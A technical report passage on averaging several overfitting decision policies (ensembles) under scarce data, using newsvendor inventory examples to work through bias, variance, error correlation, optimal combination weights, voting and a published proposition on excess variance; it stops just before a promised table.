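# Averaging overfitting policies: when an ensemble reduces overfitting under scarce data, and when it does not

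## Learned policies, overfitting and scarce data

Policy averaging means learning several decision rules from data and acting on a weighted average of their recommendations. It is an ensemble method. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have long used such methods to make predictions more stable, and policy averaging applies them to decisions, such as how much stock to order or whether to treat a patient. The method is of most interest when data are scarce. A rule learned from a small sample overfits, meaning that it fits chance patterns in that sample and so does worse on new cases than on the ones it was learned from. Averaging several overfitting rules can cancel part of this error, but it can also have no effect or make the decisions worse.

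In this report, a *policy* is a rule, learned from data, that turns what a decision-maker observes into a decision. We average K policies, the *candidates*, to get a single policy, the *ensemble*. A policy is distinct from the method that produced it, since one method run on two samples gives two policies. Much of the theory concerns how much those two policies are likely to differ.

### The newsvendor problem

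The usual test case comes from inventory control. A seller must choose an order quantity $Q$ before knowing the demand $d$. Each unit left over costs $c_o$ and each unit short costs $c_u$, so the total cost is

$$C(Q,d) = \begin{cases} c_o\,(Q-d) & \text{if the order covers demand } (Q \ge d),\\ c_u\,(d-Q) & \text{if it falls short } (Q < d). \end{cases}$$

Suppose first that the seller knows the distribution of demand, and let $F(Q)$ be the probability that demand is at most $Q$. If the seller has ordered $Q$ units, one more goes to waste with probability $F(Q)$, which costs $c_o$, and prevents a shortage with probability $1-F(Q)$, which saves $c_u$. The expected cost and the expected saving are equal when $F(Q) = c_u/(c_o+c_u)$, so the best order is that quantile of demand. If a missing unit costs three times as much as a spare one, the ratio is 0.75 and the seller should order enough to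 cover demand three times out of four. In one of the cases that *Collective Wisdom* (Cui, Hall and colleagues, 2025) simulates, demand is normal with mean 60 and standard deviation 10, and the best order at that ratio is about 66.7 units.

Real sellers have records of past demand but don't know its distribution. The standard method, *sample average approximation*, chooses the order that would have had the lowest average cost over the n recorded demands. This order is one of those demands. With 20 observations and a ratio of 0.9, it is the 18th smallest.

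Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021), in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?*, worked out this method's exact worst case over all demand distributions, measured as the expected extra cost relative to a seller who knows the distribution. The extra cost is at most 26.8% with 20 observations and at most 8.1% with 100. At a ratio of 0.9, getting the worst case below 5% takes 210 observations. They also point out that a year of weekly demand provides only tens of observations, and that older records may reflect a different market. Oddly, an additional observation can make the worst case worse.

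That result is fairly encouraging, but it concerns a policy with a single number to learn. Most sellers observe something before they order, such as the weather or the day of the week, and want the order to depend on it. The policy is then a function $Q(x)$ of the observed features $x$, and the best order is the same quantile as before, now of demand given $x$. One can learn the function directly by minimising average cost on the sample over some class of functions. *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) does this with linear rules that use only a few features. The principle is the same as for a single number, but there are many more ways to make errors. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) notes that sample average approximation can overfit badly when decisions depend on features, or when the cost function is complex and there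 are many decisions to make at once.

### Fitting the noise

Suppose a baker records hours of sunshine and demand for loaves on five days. Sunshine has no effect on demand, which scatters evenly around 50, independently from day to day. A spare loaf costs as much as a missing one, so the best order is always 50. The baker doesn't know this and sets orders using the polynomial in hours of sunshine with the lowest average cost on the sample. A polynomial of degree four can pass through any five points, so it reaches a cost of zero on the sample. The table shows two samples the baker might have drawn and the orders each would lead to on a day with half an hour of sun and on a day with five hours.

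| | 0 h | 1 h | 2 h | 3 h | 4 h | Order at 0.5 h | Order at 5 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 52 | 44 | 57 | 47 | 55 | 39.3 | 207 |
| Second sample | 48 | 55 | 45 | 54 | 46 | 58.7 | −87 |

A constant order learned from the first sample would be 52, the middle value. Its average cost on the sample is 4.2 per day, while the polynomial's is zero. On a new day with five hours of sun and demand of 50, the constant order leaves two loaves unsold and the polynomial leaves 157.

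The literature uses "overfitting" for two things, and this example combines them. The more common meaning is a gap between training cost and *out-of-sample cost*, the average cost on cases not used in learning. *Learning and Decision-Making with Data* (2021) defines overfitting this way, as error on the sample underestimating error outside it. Some gap is almost unavoidable, and Iyengar and colleagues attribute it to what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. For an order fixed in advance, average cost on the sample is an unbiased estimate of true cost. The learned order, however, is chosen because it had the lowest cost on this sample, so its sample cost is no higher than that of the truly best order, while its true cost is no lower. Training cost is therefore too low on average, and richer classes of functions give more chances to find a policy whose cost is low only on the sample.

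The gap between training and out-of-sample cost can be large. In a simulation with 20 data points, Cui and colleagues found that a small neural network had an average training cost of 11.31 and an out-of-sample cost of 39.96. A seller who knew the true distribution would have had a cost of 16.25. The network's training cost was below even that, which is a fairly sure sign that it had fitted noise. With 500 points, the training cost was 15.83 and the out-of-sample cost was 17.00.

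Measuring the gap requires holding some data out of training, which is a problem when data are scarce. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2021) argues that in problems with many uncertain quantities and few observations of each, holding out even a small amount of data can badly degrade the policy being tested.

The other meaning of overfitting is *excess variance*. Cui and colleagues consider a case where the right policy is a polynomial of degree p and the learned one has a higher degree. They split the learned polynomial into a correctly specified part, which has the terms up to degree p, and a superfluous part, which has the higher terms. The degree of overfitting is the variance of the whole policy over possible samples, minus the variance of the correctly specified part. For the baker, the right policy is a constant, so the correctly specified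 part is the constant term. If σ² is the variance of a single day's demand, the excess is about 0.6σ² on a day with half an hour of sun and 250σ² on a day with five hours.

These two measures can disagree. A constant order chosen by sample average approximation has some gap, because it too was chosen to minimize training cost, but it has no superfluous terms and so no excess variance. Adding a random number to every order would raise the variance without making training cost any more misleading. A theorem about one measure therefore does not necessarily hold for the other. Held-out data reveal the gap for the sample at hand, whereas variance depends on other samples that could have been drawn.

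### Bias, variance and noise

Variance is one of three parts into which statisticians divide expected error. For squared error the division is exact, and Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, states it in the standard form:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

*Bias* is the gap between the best decision and the average decision a learning method gives over possible training samples. *Variance* is how much the learned decision changes from one sample or training run to another. *Noise* is the cost that remains even when the true distribution is known, because demand is random. The newsvendor's cost is not a squared error, so the three parts do not simply add up, but they are still the right things to look for.

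The baker's polynomial has no bias. At any given amount of sunshine, its order is a weighted sum of the five recorded demands, with weights that add up to one, so it averages exactly 50 over all possible samples. Its error comes entirely from variance. One candidate policy in the simulation by Cui and colleagues has the opposite fault, because it assumes that demand varies linearly with the feature when the true relation has a hump. With 20 data points, its cost was 28.37 in training and 29.69 out of sample. It hardly overfits, but it is still a poor policy because a straight line cannot fit the hump, however much data is available.

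A more complex model does not always have less bias and more variance, though textbooks often say it does. Curth tested this rule on a predictor that averages the outcomes of the k training cases nearest to the new one, so a smaller k makes a more complex model. With 100 training cases and five features, simplifying the model by raising k from 1 towards 10 lowered both bias and variance on new cases. This happened because even the nearest training case is some distance from the new one, and the average of several neighbours can match it more closely than any single neighbour does. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, found that making a neural network more complex by widening it could also reduce both, even with only 100 training images. A large number of parameters is therefore weak evidence that a policy overfits.

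### Two sources of variance

The baker's orders vary only with the sample. A trained neural network also varies with its random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) lists these as the starting weights, the order of the data and any random alterations to the training examples. With all three fixed, repeated runs produce the same network. But training is very sensitive to small changes. In short training runs, pairs of networks that differed at the start only by a slight change to one weight disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of predictions, not far below the roughly 8.5% for pairs with entirely different seeds.

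Neal and colleagues separate the two sources with a standard identity. Let $S$ be the sample, $O$ the randomness of the training run and $h$ the network's output on a given case. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = \mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{Var}_O(h \mid S)] + \mathrm{Var}_S(\mathbb{E}_O[h \mid S]).$$

The first term is the variance from seeds on a fixed sample, averaged over samples. The second is the variance that would remain after averaging infinitely many networks trained on the same sample. Averaging over more seeds shrinks the first term and requires only computing time, but the second depends on data that the decision-maker does not have.

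*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) compares variation from random seeds with variation from the training targets, in a simulation based on a large protein dataset. The simulation used two sets of 50 networks, one in which every network had the same target values and one in which each network had freshly simulated ones. Below 5,000 data points, the targets caused most of the variation. This is a single simulation and the 5,000-point threshold will differ elsewhere, but one would expect the targets to matter more when data are scarce. Averaging over seeds alone then reduces only the smaller share of the variation. Bagging, which trains the same method on many resamples of one dataset, is meant to reduce the larger share without new data.

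### Averaging, voting and selection

There are several ways to combine K candidates into a single decision, and they can give different results. Suppose three candidates estimate the effect of a treatment on a patient as +1, +2 and −9. Averaging the estimates gives −2, so the patient goes untreated. If each candidate instead votes according to the sign of its estimate, the majority favors treatment. Averaging those votes means treating the patient with probability two thirds. Barnhard, Opocher and Singh (2026) propose this last rule in *Stable Policy Learning* and distinguish it from the other two. They keep the fraction because a final yes-or-no threshold can make the decision jump when the data change only slightly.

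The order of operations matters for the baker too. Since an order of −87 loaves is impossible, it makes sense to treat it as zero. But doing so before averaging with 207 gives 103.5, which is further from 50 than ordering nothing, while averaging −87 and 207 first gives 60.

Selection keeps one candidate and discards the rest. It is the special case of a weighted average where one weight is 1 and the others are 0, which Cui and colleagues call a horse race. Voting can also select a model. In *Subsampled Ensemble Can Improve Generalization Tail Exponentially*, Qian, Ying and colleagues (2024) train a model on each of many subsamples and keep the model that turns up most often. When decisions are continuous, no two models coincide, so they keep the one that most often comes close to the lowest objective value on random subsamples. The result is one of the original models rather than a blend,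 despite the word "ensemble" in the title.

The average of several bad policies can beat all of them because it can recommend something that none of them did, whereas a selected policy can at best match the best candidate. For five hours of sun, the baker's two polynomials give 207 and −87 loaves, which are wrong by 157 and 137, while their mean of 60 is wrong by 10. These invented numbers favor averaging, since the two samples lead to errors that nearly cancel. If both samples had contained the same chance variations, both polynomials would have given 207, and so would their mean. A baker with one week of records also has only one of the two samples.

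## How averaging changes error: variance, correlation and bias

The mean of the baker's two polynomials came out near 50 because one order was far too high and the other far too low. How much averaging helps in general depends on how often candidates err in opposite directions, which the error correlation ρ measures. Let $h_1,\dots,h_K$ be the decisions that K candidates recommend in one case. Suppose that each has variance σ² over possible samples and training runs, and that every pair has correlation ρ. (From here on, σ² is the variance of a candidate's decision, not of a day's demand.) The variance of their sum consists of K variances of σ² each and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing the sum by K to get the mean $\bar h$ divides its variance by K², so

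$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar h) = \frac{K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2}{K^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right].$$

With σ² = 100, the variance of the mean is as follows.

| Candidates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 | 95 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 91 |
| 100 | 1 | 50.5 | 90.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 50 | 90 |

Adding candidates shrinks only the second term. At ρ = 0.9, averaging ten candidates removes 9% of the variance of a single candidate, and adding ninety more removes less than another 1%.

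Even when errors are uncorrelated, averaging the results of a bad method can take far more data than using a better one. On a day with five hours of sun, the baker's polynomial order has 251 times the variance of a single day's demand, while the plain mean of five recorded demands has one fifth of that day's variance. To match the plain mean by averaging polynomials, the baker would need 1,255 of them, each learned from its own five days of records.

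The ensemble's bias, by contrast, is the mean of the candidates' biases, because its average decision is the mean of their average decisions. If every candidate orders eight loaves too many on average, the ensemble does too, and this adds 64 to its expected squared error however many candidates there are. The straight-line policy that Cui and colleagues simulated has this problem because a mean of straight lines is another straight line, which still cannot fit the hump.

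Biases in opposite directions offset each other when averaged. If one method orders eight units too many on average and another orders four too few, their mean orders two too many. The squared biases of the two methods average 40, while the ensemble's squared bias is 4. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) calls this difference of 36 the disparity and shows that it is zero when all candidates come from the same method. Averaging many retrained copies of one method therefore cannot reduce its bias. Averaging different methods can, but two methods that make the same simplification will probably err in the same direction.

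### Disagreement between candidates

The variance formula averages over samples that the decision-maker never sees. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived a companion identity for squared error that holds in every single case. Let $y$ be the right decision, and split each candidate's error into two parts, $h_k - y = (h_k - \bar h) + (\bar h - y)$. Now square both sides and average over the candidates. The cross term drops out because deviations from a mean add up to zero, which leaves

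$$\underbrace{(\bar h - y)^2}_{\text{ensemble error}} = \underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k (h_k-y)^2}_{\text{mean member error}} - \underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k (h_k-\bar h)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Suppose the right order is 50 and three candidates recommend 48, 60 and 66. Their squared errors are 4, 100 and 256, with a mean of 120. The ensemble orders their average, 58, and the candidates' squared distances from 58 are 100, 4 and 64, with a mean of 56. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 120 − 56 = 64, which equals (58 − 50)².

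Disagreement is never negative, so the ensemble's error is never higher than the average error of its members. But it can be much higher than the best member's error, as it is here, because the identity doesn't limit how far that error can fall below the average. A seller who knew that the first candidate was the best should follow it, but one who would otherwise pick among the three at random does better to average them, which gives an error of 64 instead of an expected 120. The average member is the right comparison when all the candidates come from one method and nobody can tell in advance which is best.

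*AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026), a paper on automated search for network designs, sets the two formulas side by side. For candidates with equal variance and equal bias, the expected disagreement is

$$\sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

For ten candidates with σ² = 100 and ρ = 0.5, this is 45, which equals the drop from 100 to 55 in the table. Unlike the errors, disagreement can be computed without knowing the right decision, so Krogh and Vedelsby suggested estimating it from cases without recorded outcomes. But disagreement doesn't measure safety, because candidates with a strong common bias agree closely and are all wrong.

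Making the candidates disagree more reduces the ensemble's error only if the mean member error rises by less than the disagreement. Suppose two candidates both order 58 when the right order is 50. Adding 10 to one order and subtracting 10 from the other raises disagreement from 0 to 100 and the mean member error from 64 to 164. The ensemble still orders 58, so its error does not change. Training methods that increase disagreement usually affect the mean member error too.

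*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that extra diversity among an ensemble's members does not guarantee a lower loss. Two experiments support this. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on 200 examples of a square wave, withholding a different set of examples from each network to make the networks differ. Withholding 40 examples gave about the same ensemble error as withholding none, and in other set-ups withholding examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small and larger networks at recognizing handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but the larger ones made the better ensemble because their individual bias and variance were much lower.

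### Weights for unequal candidates

Equal weights are the natural choice for candidates of equal quality. For two unequal ones, Bates and Granger worked out the best weights in 1969. As *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) recounts, their example was a pair of forecasts of the passenger miles that airlines flew in 1953. Suppose both candidates are unbiased, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. If the first gets weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the variance of the combination is

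$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

This is a quadratic in $w$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}, \qquad \text{minimum variance} = \frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

The next table applies this to candidates with variances 100 and 400.

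| ρ | Best weight on the worse candidate | Variance with best weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 80 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 175 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 80 | 205 |

The better candidate alone has a variance of 100, so the equal-weight mean is worse than that candidate in all three rows. With uncorrelated errors, an equal-weight mean of two candidates beats the better one only if the worse one's variance is less than three times the better one's.

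At ρ = 0.5, the worse candidate adds nothing useful to the average, because its error is the first candidate's error plus unrelated noise that averages to zero.

The weight is negative at ρ = 0.8 because the second candidate tends to make the same mistakes as the first, only 1.6 times as large. If the first orders 60 and the second 66, both have probably ordered too much, the second by more, so the right order is probably below 60. The best combination is 58. According to Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues in *The forecast combination puzzle*, both weights lie between zero and one only if the correlation is smaller than the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. In this example the limit is 10/20, or 0.5.

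With known variances and correlations, the best combination is never worse than the best member, because it can put all the weight on that member. In practice, the weights have to be estimated from data, so they can be wrong. If a seller uses the weights for ρ = 0.8 and the true correlation is 0.5, the variance is 133 instead of the expected 80, and the seller would have done better with the first candidate alone. One of the weights in this example is negative, which Krogh and Vedelsby did not allow. Under their rule, a candidate that is too inaccurate or too closely correlated with the others gets a weight of zero.

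### Why candidates from one dataset are correlated

So far we have treated ρ as a free parameter. When data are scarce, however, the candidates usually learn from the same dataset, and this alone makes their errors correlated. The split between seed variance and sample variance determines how correlated they are.

Take two networks trained on the same sample $S$ with independent seeds. Once $S$ is fixed, nothing connects them, so their covariance can only come from the sample. It equals the sample variance, and therefore

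$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_S(\mathbb{E}_O[h\mid S])}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar h) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_S(\mathbb{E}_O[h\mid S])}_{\text{sample variance}} + \frac1K\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{Var}_O(h\mid S)]}_{\text{seed variance}}.$$

The correlation is the sample's share of the total variance. If the total variance is 100, with 80 from the sample and 20 from the seeds, then ρ = 0.8. Averaging ten networks reduces the variance to 82, and adding more networks can't reduce it below 80. If the shares were reversed, averaging ten networks would reduce it to 28.

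When only one dataset is available, close agreement between networks that differ only in their seeds is weak evidence that a policy has not overfitted. These networks scatter around a common centre, and their spread reflects only the seed variance of 20. The other 80 is the variance of the centre itself, which would show up only with a second dataset.

Neal and colleagues measured both terms on two collections of small images, training 100 networks at each width, with ten seeds on each of ten training samples. As the networks became wider, the seed variance fell, while the sample variance rose slowly and then levelled off. For very wide networks, nearly all the variance came from the sample, so ρ was close to one and averaging over seeds could remove little of the variance. The protein simulation in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* implies that ρ was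 also above 0.5 with fewer than 5,000 data points, so averaging over seeds would have removed less than half of the variance.

Randomizing more aspects of training does not necessarily help either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* found that in networks trained for 64 passes through the data, varying any one of the three sources of randomness in training produced as much variance as varying all three.

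On the other hand, seed variance can include some of the error caused by noisy data. Two networks with different starting weights may fit the same noise differently, and averaging reduces the part of the error that differs between them. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) analyses a simplified network in which the variances due to noise and to starting weights both grow without limit at certain network sizes. Averaging ten networks trained on one dataset suppressed both peaks.

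Bagging varies the data as well as the seed, but its resamples all come from one dataset and share that dataset's sampling error. Suppose a policy orders the mean of the recorded demands, and let V be the variance of that mean over possible samples. The mean of a random resample of the same size, drawn with replacement, has a variance of nearly 2V, of which V comes from the original sample and the rest from the resampling. Two such means have a correlation of about 0.5, so averaging thousands of them reduces the variance only to about V, the same as without resampling. Bagging helps more when a method reacts abruptly to small changes in the data, as decision trees do, because the average over resamples is then a smoother rule than the method would learn from the original records.

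### Convex costs

Squared error is convenient, but a shop pays for waste and shortages. Part of the result carries over to every *convex* cost, meaning one where a straight line between two points of its graph never passes below the graph. For such a cost $C$, Jensen's inequality states that

$$C(\bar h) \le \frac1K\sum_k C(h_k).$$

Because the newsvendor cost is convex, an averaged order never costs more than the members' orders do on average. As before, it can still cost more than the best member's order.

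The exact link between disagreement and gain does not carry over. Suppose a spare unit costs 1, a missing unit costs 3, and two candidates order 60 and 70. If demand is 65, they cost 15 and 5, an average of 10, while their mean order of 65 costs nothing. If demand is 50, they cost 10 and 20, and their mean order costs 15, the same as their average. The disagreement is the same in both cases, but averaging brings a gain only in the first, because the newsvendor cost is a straight line on either side of demand. The mean of two orders therefore costs less than their average cost only when demand falls between them. For objectives that are linear in the decision everywhere, averaging never produces this gain.

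Wood and colleagues asked for which losses one can still define a disagreement term that does not depend on the outcome. They found one for the Bregman divergences, a family that includes squared error and the log loss common in classification. For these losses,

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}.$$

However, each loss requires its own way of combining predictions. Squared error uses the ordinary mean. Log loss uses a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This combines forecasts of 0.7 and 0.97 into 0.897, while the ordinary mean gives 0.835. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022) extended the law of total variance in a similar way, so the split between sample and seeds is not limited to squared error.

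*Bias-variance decompositions* (Heskes, 2025) settled an open question by proving that essentially no other losses have such a decomposition. Among continuous losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction, only Bregman divergences and losses that a change of variables turns into one split cleanly into noise, bias and variance. Absolute error does not, and the newsvendor cost is absolute error when spare and missing units cost the same. Inventory decisions therefore have no equally simple formula, and the gain from averaging has to be worked out from the distribution of demand.

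### More candidates

*Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) examines whether a larger ensemble is better than a smaller one. Jensen's inequality, which compares an ensemble with its members, also helps answer this question. The mean of K decisions equals the mean of the decisions of the K smaller ensembles formed by leaving out one member at a time. With a convex loss, the full ensemble's loss is therefore at most the average loss of those smaller ensembles. If the members are interchangeable, so that their order carries no information, the smaller ensembles all have the same expected loss, and adding a member never raises it.

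Adding a candidate to an average can increase its variance when the candidates are not interchangeable. If two independent candidates each have a variance of 100, their mean has a variance of 50. Adding a copy of the first raises the variance of the mean to about 56, even though the copy is as good as the others, because the first candidate's errors now have two thirds of the weight. Near-copies have almost the same effect, for example when someone averages five versions of one model with a single version of another.

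Mattei and Garreau hold the dataset fixed, so they can treat networks with different seeds as independent despite the correlations above. Adding seeds then brings the expected cost down towards that of an infinitely large ensemble trained on the same data, but that ensemble may still overfit badly. Very heavy-tailed errors are another exception. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, whose variance is infinite, the mean error of any number of independent candidates has the same distribution as the error of one.

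### Votes and impossible compromises

When the loss is not convex, averaging can increase it. Mattei and Garreau used data in which about 450 people had predicted the audience score, out of 100, of each of 20 films. They averaged the guesses of random groups of up to 50 people and showed the results for three of the films. Squared error fell as the groups grew. They then used two losses that flatten out once an error exceeds about 10 points, so that a huge miss is penalized hardly more than a large one. For two of the three films, the average guess was more than 10 points off, and these losses rose with group size. When the crowd's average is far off, a single erratic guess can still land near the true score by chance, but averaging over a larger group makes this less likely.

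Majority votes have the same weakness. If three members are each wrong with probability p, independently of each other, the vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is lower than p only when p is below one half. The vote's error is 22% for p = 0.3 and 65% for p = 0.6. In the second case, adding members increases the error further, to about 75% with 11 members and 98% with 101.

Both effects appear in Mattei and Garreau's melanoma test. They trained a network on 1,548 images to tell melanomas from harmless growths, then averaged the outputs of many versions of the network, each with a random half of certain units switched off. Log loss, which is convex, fell steadily as they added versions. Accuracy had no clear trend overall. It rose on images that a very large ensemble would classify correctly and fell on those it would get wrong.

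A majority vote can also do worse than its members when each member is right most of the time. Suppose three rules each choose the wrong treatment for 6 of 20 patients, with rules one and two both wrong on 3 patients, one and three on another 3, and two and three on 3 more. The majority is then wrong on 9 patients, or 45%, although each rule alone is wrong on 30%. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, shows that the vote's error rate is never more than twice the members' average, and *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) notes that contrived examples reach that limit.

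*When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) gives a condition called competence that rules this out. Roughly, narrow majorities for the wrong answer must be no more common than equally narrow majorities for the right one. A competent ensemble's vote is at least as accurate as its average member. The condition held broadly in that paper's tests, so the example of the 20 patients shows a possible outcome rather than a typical one. But for any particular group of patients, the vote may still be among mostly wrong members, even if those members do well overall.

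Finally, the average of two good decisions may be a bad decision. Suppose a shop knows it will need 10 units. Each missing unit costs 3, and any delivery costs a fixed 30. Ordering nothing costs 30, and so does ordering 10. Ordering 5, the average of the two, costs 45, because the shop pays for the delivery and is still 5 units short. The fixed charge makes the cost non-convex, so Jensen's inequality doesn't apply. If the supplier sells only in boxes of 10, the shop can't order 5.

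Mattei and Garreau avoid impossible averages by enlarging the set of permitted decisions to include every average. For a yes-or-no decision, this means allowing fractions between zero and one. A shop can treat such a fraction as a probability and toss a coin between ordering 0 and 10. Its expected cost is then 30, the average of the two candidates' costs. Randomizing avoids the harm of the bad compromise but gives up any gain over the average member.

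## A theorem on averaging two overfitting decision policies

For the newsvendor cost, the gain from averaging depends on the distribution of demand. Cui and colleagues calculated the gain for two candidates and normally distributed demand. Some of their results concern the expected cost of the averaged order, and one concerns its excess variance. The expected cost and excess variance can move in opposite directions.

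### The best weights and the saving

Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be the orders that two candidates recommend in one case. Cui and colleagues assume that the orders are jointly normal over possible samples, with the same mean μ, the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ below one. Demand is normal with mean $\mu_d$ and variance $\sigma_d^2$, and independent of both orders. The candidates are fitted to past demand and the order has to meet future demand, so independence is reasonable when demand is unrelated from day to day. It fails if busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks.

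Under these assumptions the surplus $Q-d$ is also normal, with mean $m=\mu-\mu_d$ and variance $s^2=\sigma^2+\sigma_d^2$. The expected newsvendor cost is then

$$J=(c_o+c_u)\,s\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right)+m\left[c_o\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right)-c_u\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{m}{s}\right)\right],$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $s$ is $(c_o+c_u)\,\varphi(m/s)$, which is always positive. So if two orders have the same mean, the less variable one costs less, whatever the unit costs are.

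Weights that add up to one leave the common mean μ unchanged, so the best weights are the ones that minimise the variance. With weight $w$ on the first candidate, the variance is

$$\sigma^2\left[w^2+(1-w)^2+2\rho w(1-w)\right]=\sigma^2\left[\frac{1+\rho}{2}+2(1-\rho)\left(w-\tfrac12\right)^2\right].$$

This variance is smallest at $w=\tfrac12$, where it equals $(1+\rho)\sigma^2/2$, the same as in the general formula for K candidates with K = 2. The result is Proposition 3 of the paper, which also shows that equal weights minimise the newsvendor cost, even when a shortage costs much more than a surplus.

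Suppose a spare unit costs 1, a missing unit costs 3, and the orders and demand each have variance 100. Suppose also that each candidate's average order equals mean demand, so $m=0$. The cost is then $4s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $1.6s$.

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the averaged order | Variance of the surplus | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as one candidate) | 100 | 200 | 22.6 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 195 | 22.3 |
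| 0.5 | 75 | 175 | 21.1 |
| 0 | 50 | 150 | 19.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 100 | 16.0 |

At ρ = 0.5, averaging removes a quarter of the order's variance but only 6.5% of the cost, because demand noise makes even an order with no variance cost 16.0. The noisier demand is, the smaller the percentage saved. Averaging two uncorrelated candidates saves 13% here, but would save 29% if the variance of demand were 1 and about 0.25% if it were 10,000. Cui and colleagues plot the saving for demand variances of 1, 10 and 100 and find the same decline.

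Part of the 16.0 is avoidable, but not by averaging these two candidates, because both order too little on average and so does their mean. Shortages cost three times as much as surpluses, so the right order is 6.7 units above mean demand. A seller who knew the distribution would order that amount and pay only 12.7.

### Other distributions

Equal weights are often best even without normality. Suppose that swapping the two candidates leaves their joint distribution unchanged and that the cost is convex. The expected cost is then a convex function of $w$ with the same value at $w$ and $1-w$, so it is lowest at $w = 1/2$.

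*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for squared error and for a family of scores that rate probability forecasts. Equal weights are best for any number of candidates if all have the same expected score and every pair is equally far apart on average. Two candidates form only one pair, so equal expected squared error is enough, even if one candidate's error comes from bias and the other's from variance.

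Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *Beyond Expected Profit*, give a newsvendor guarantee that holds for every demand distribution. It covers policies that order a weighted average of the recorded demands, with fixed weights assigned by rank. Sample average approximation, which orders a single one of those demands, is one such policy. A seller with n + 1 observations can use a policy designed for n by leaving out each observation in turn, applying the policy to the other n, and averaging the n + 1 resulting orders. By Besbes and Rieger's measure of risk, the averaged order does at least as well as the original policy does with n observations. Jensen's inequality gives the same result for expected cost. But this does not show that averaging beats a single policy designed for all n + 1 observations, because the comparison is with a policy that has one fewer.

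### When averaging reduces excess variance

Cui and colleagues measure overfitting by excess variance, and their Proposition 9 gives conditions under which averaging reduces it. They write each candidate as $Q_i=\beta_i+\delta_i$, where $\beta_i$ is the correctly specified part, or correct part for short, and $\delta_i$ is the superfluous or overfitting part. Let $\sigma_\beta^2$ be the variance of each correct part and $\rho_\beta$ the correlation between the two correct parts. The excess variances are

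$$\underbrace{\sigma^2-\sigma_\beta^2}_{\text{one candidate}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{(1+\rho)\sigma^2}{2}-\frac{(1+\rho_\beta)\sigma_\beta^2}{2}}_{\text{their average}}.$$

The proposition states that the average has the smaller excess variance if

$$\sigma^2>\sigma_\beta^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\rho\sigma^2<\rho_\beta\sigma_\beta^2.$$

The first condition means that the candidates overfit. The second requires the covariance between the two whole policies to be lower than the covariance between their correct parts alone.

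That condition is hard to meet when data are scarce. Two policies learned from the same records tend to fit the same noise, which usually raises their covariance. Even if the overfitting parts are noise, independent of each other and of the correct parts, the two covariances are equal, so the strict inequality fails. Yet averaging helps in that case, because it halves the excess variance.

The paper does not give the exact condition, but we can derive it here by subtracting the second excess variance from the first:

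$$\text{reduction in excess variance}=\tfrac12\left[(1-\rho)\sigma^2-(1-\rho_\beta)\sigma_\beta^2\right].$$

Averaging therefore reduces excess variance exactly when

$$(1-\rho)\sigma^2>(1-\rho_\beta)\sigma_\beta^2.$$

The published conditions are sufficient but not necessary for this one. If $\sigma^2$ is larger than $\sigma_\beta^2$ and $\rho\sigma^2$ is smaller than $\rho_\beta\sigma_\beta^2$, then $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$ is larger than $(1-\rho_\beta)\sigma_\beta^2$. The difference $Q_1-Q_2$ has variance $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, and the difference between the correct parts has variance $2(1-\rho_\beta)\sigma_\beta^2$, so the exact condition requires the whole policies to differ from each other more than their correct parts do.

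The next table applies both tests to four invented cases.

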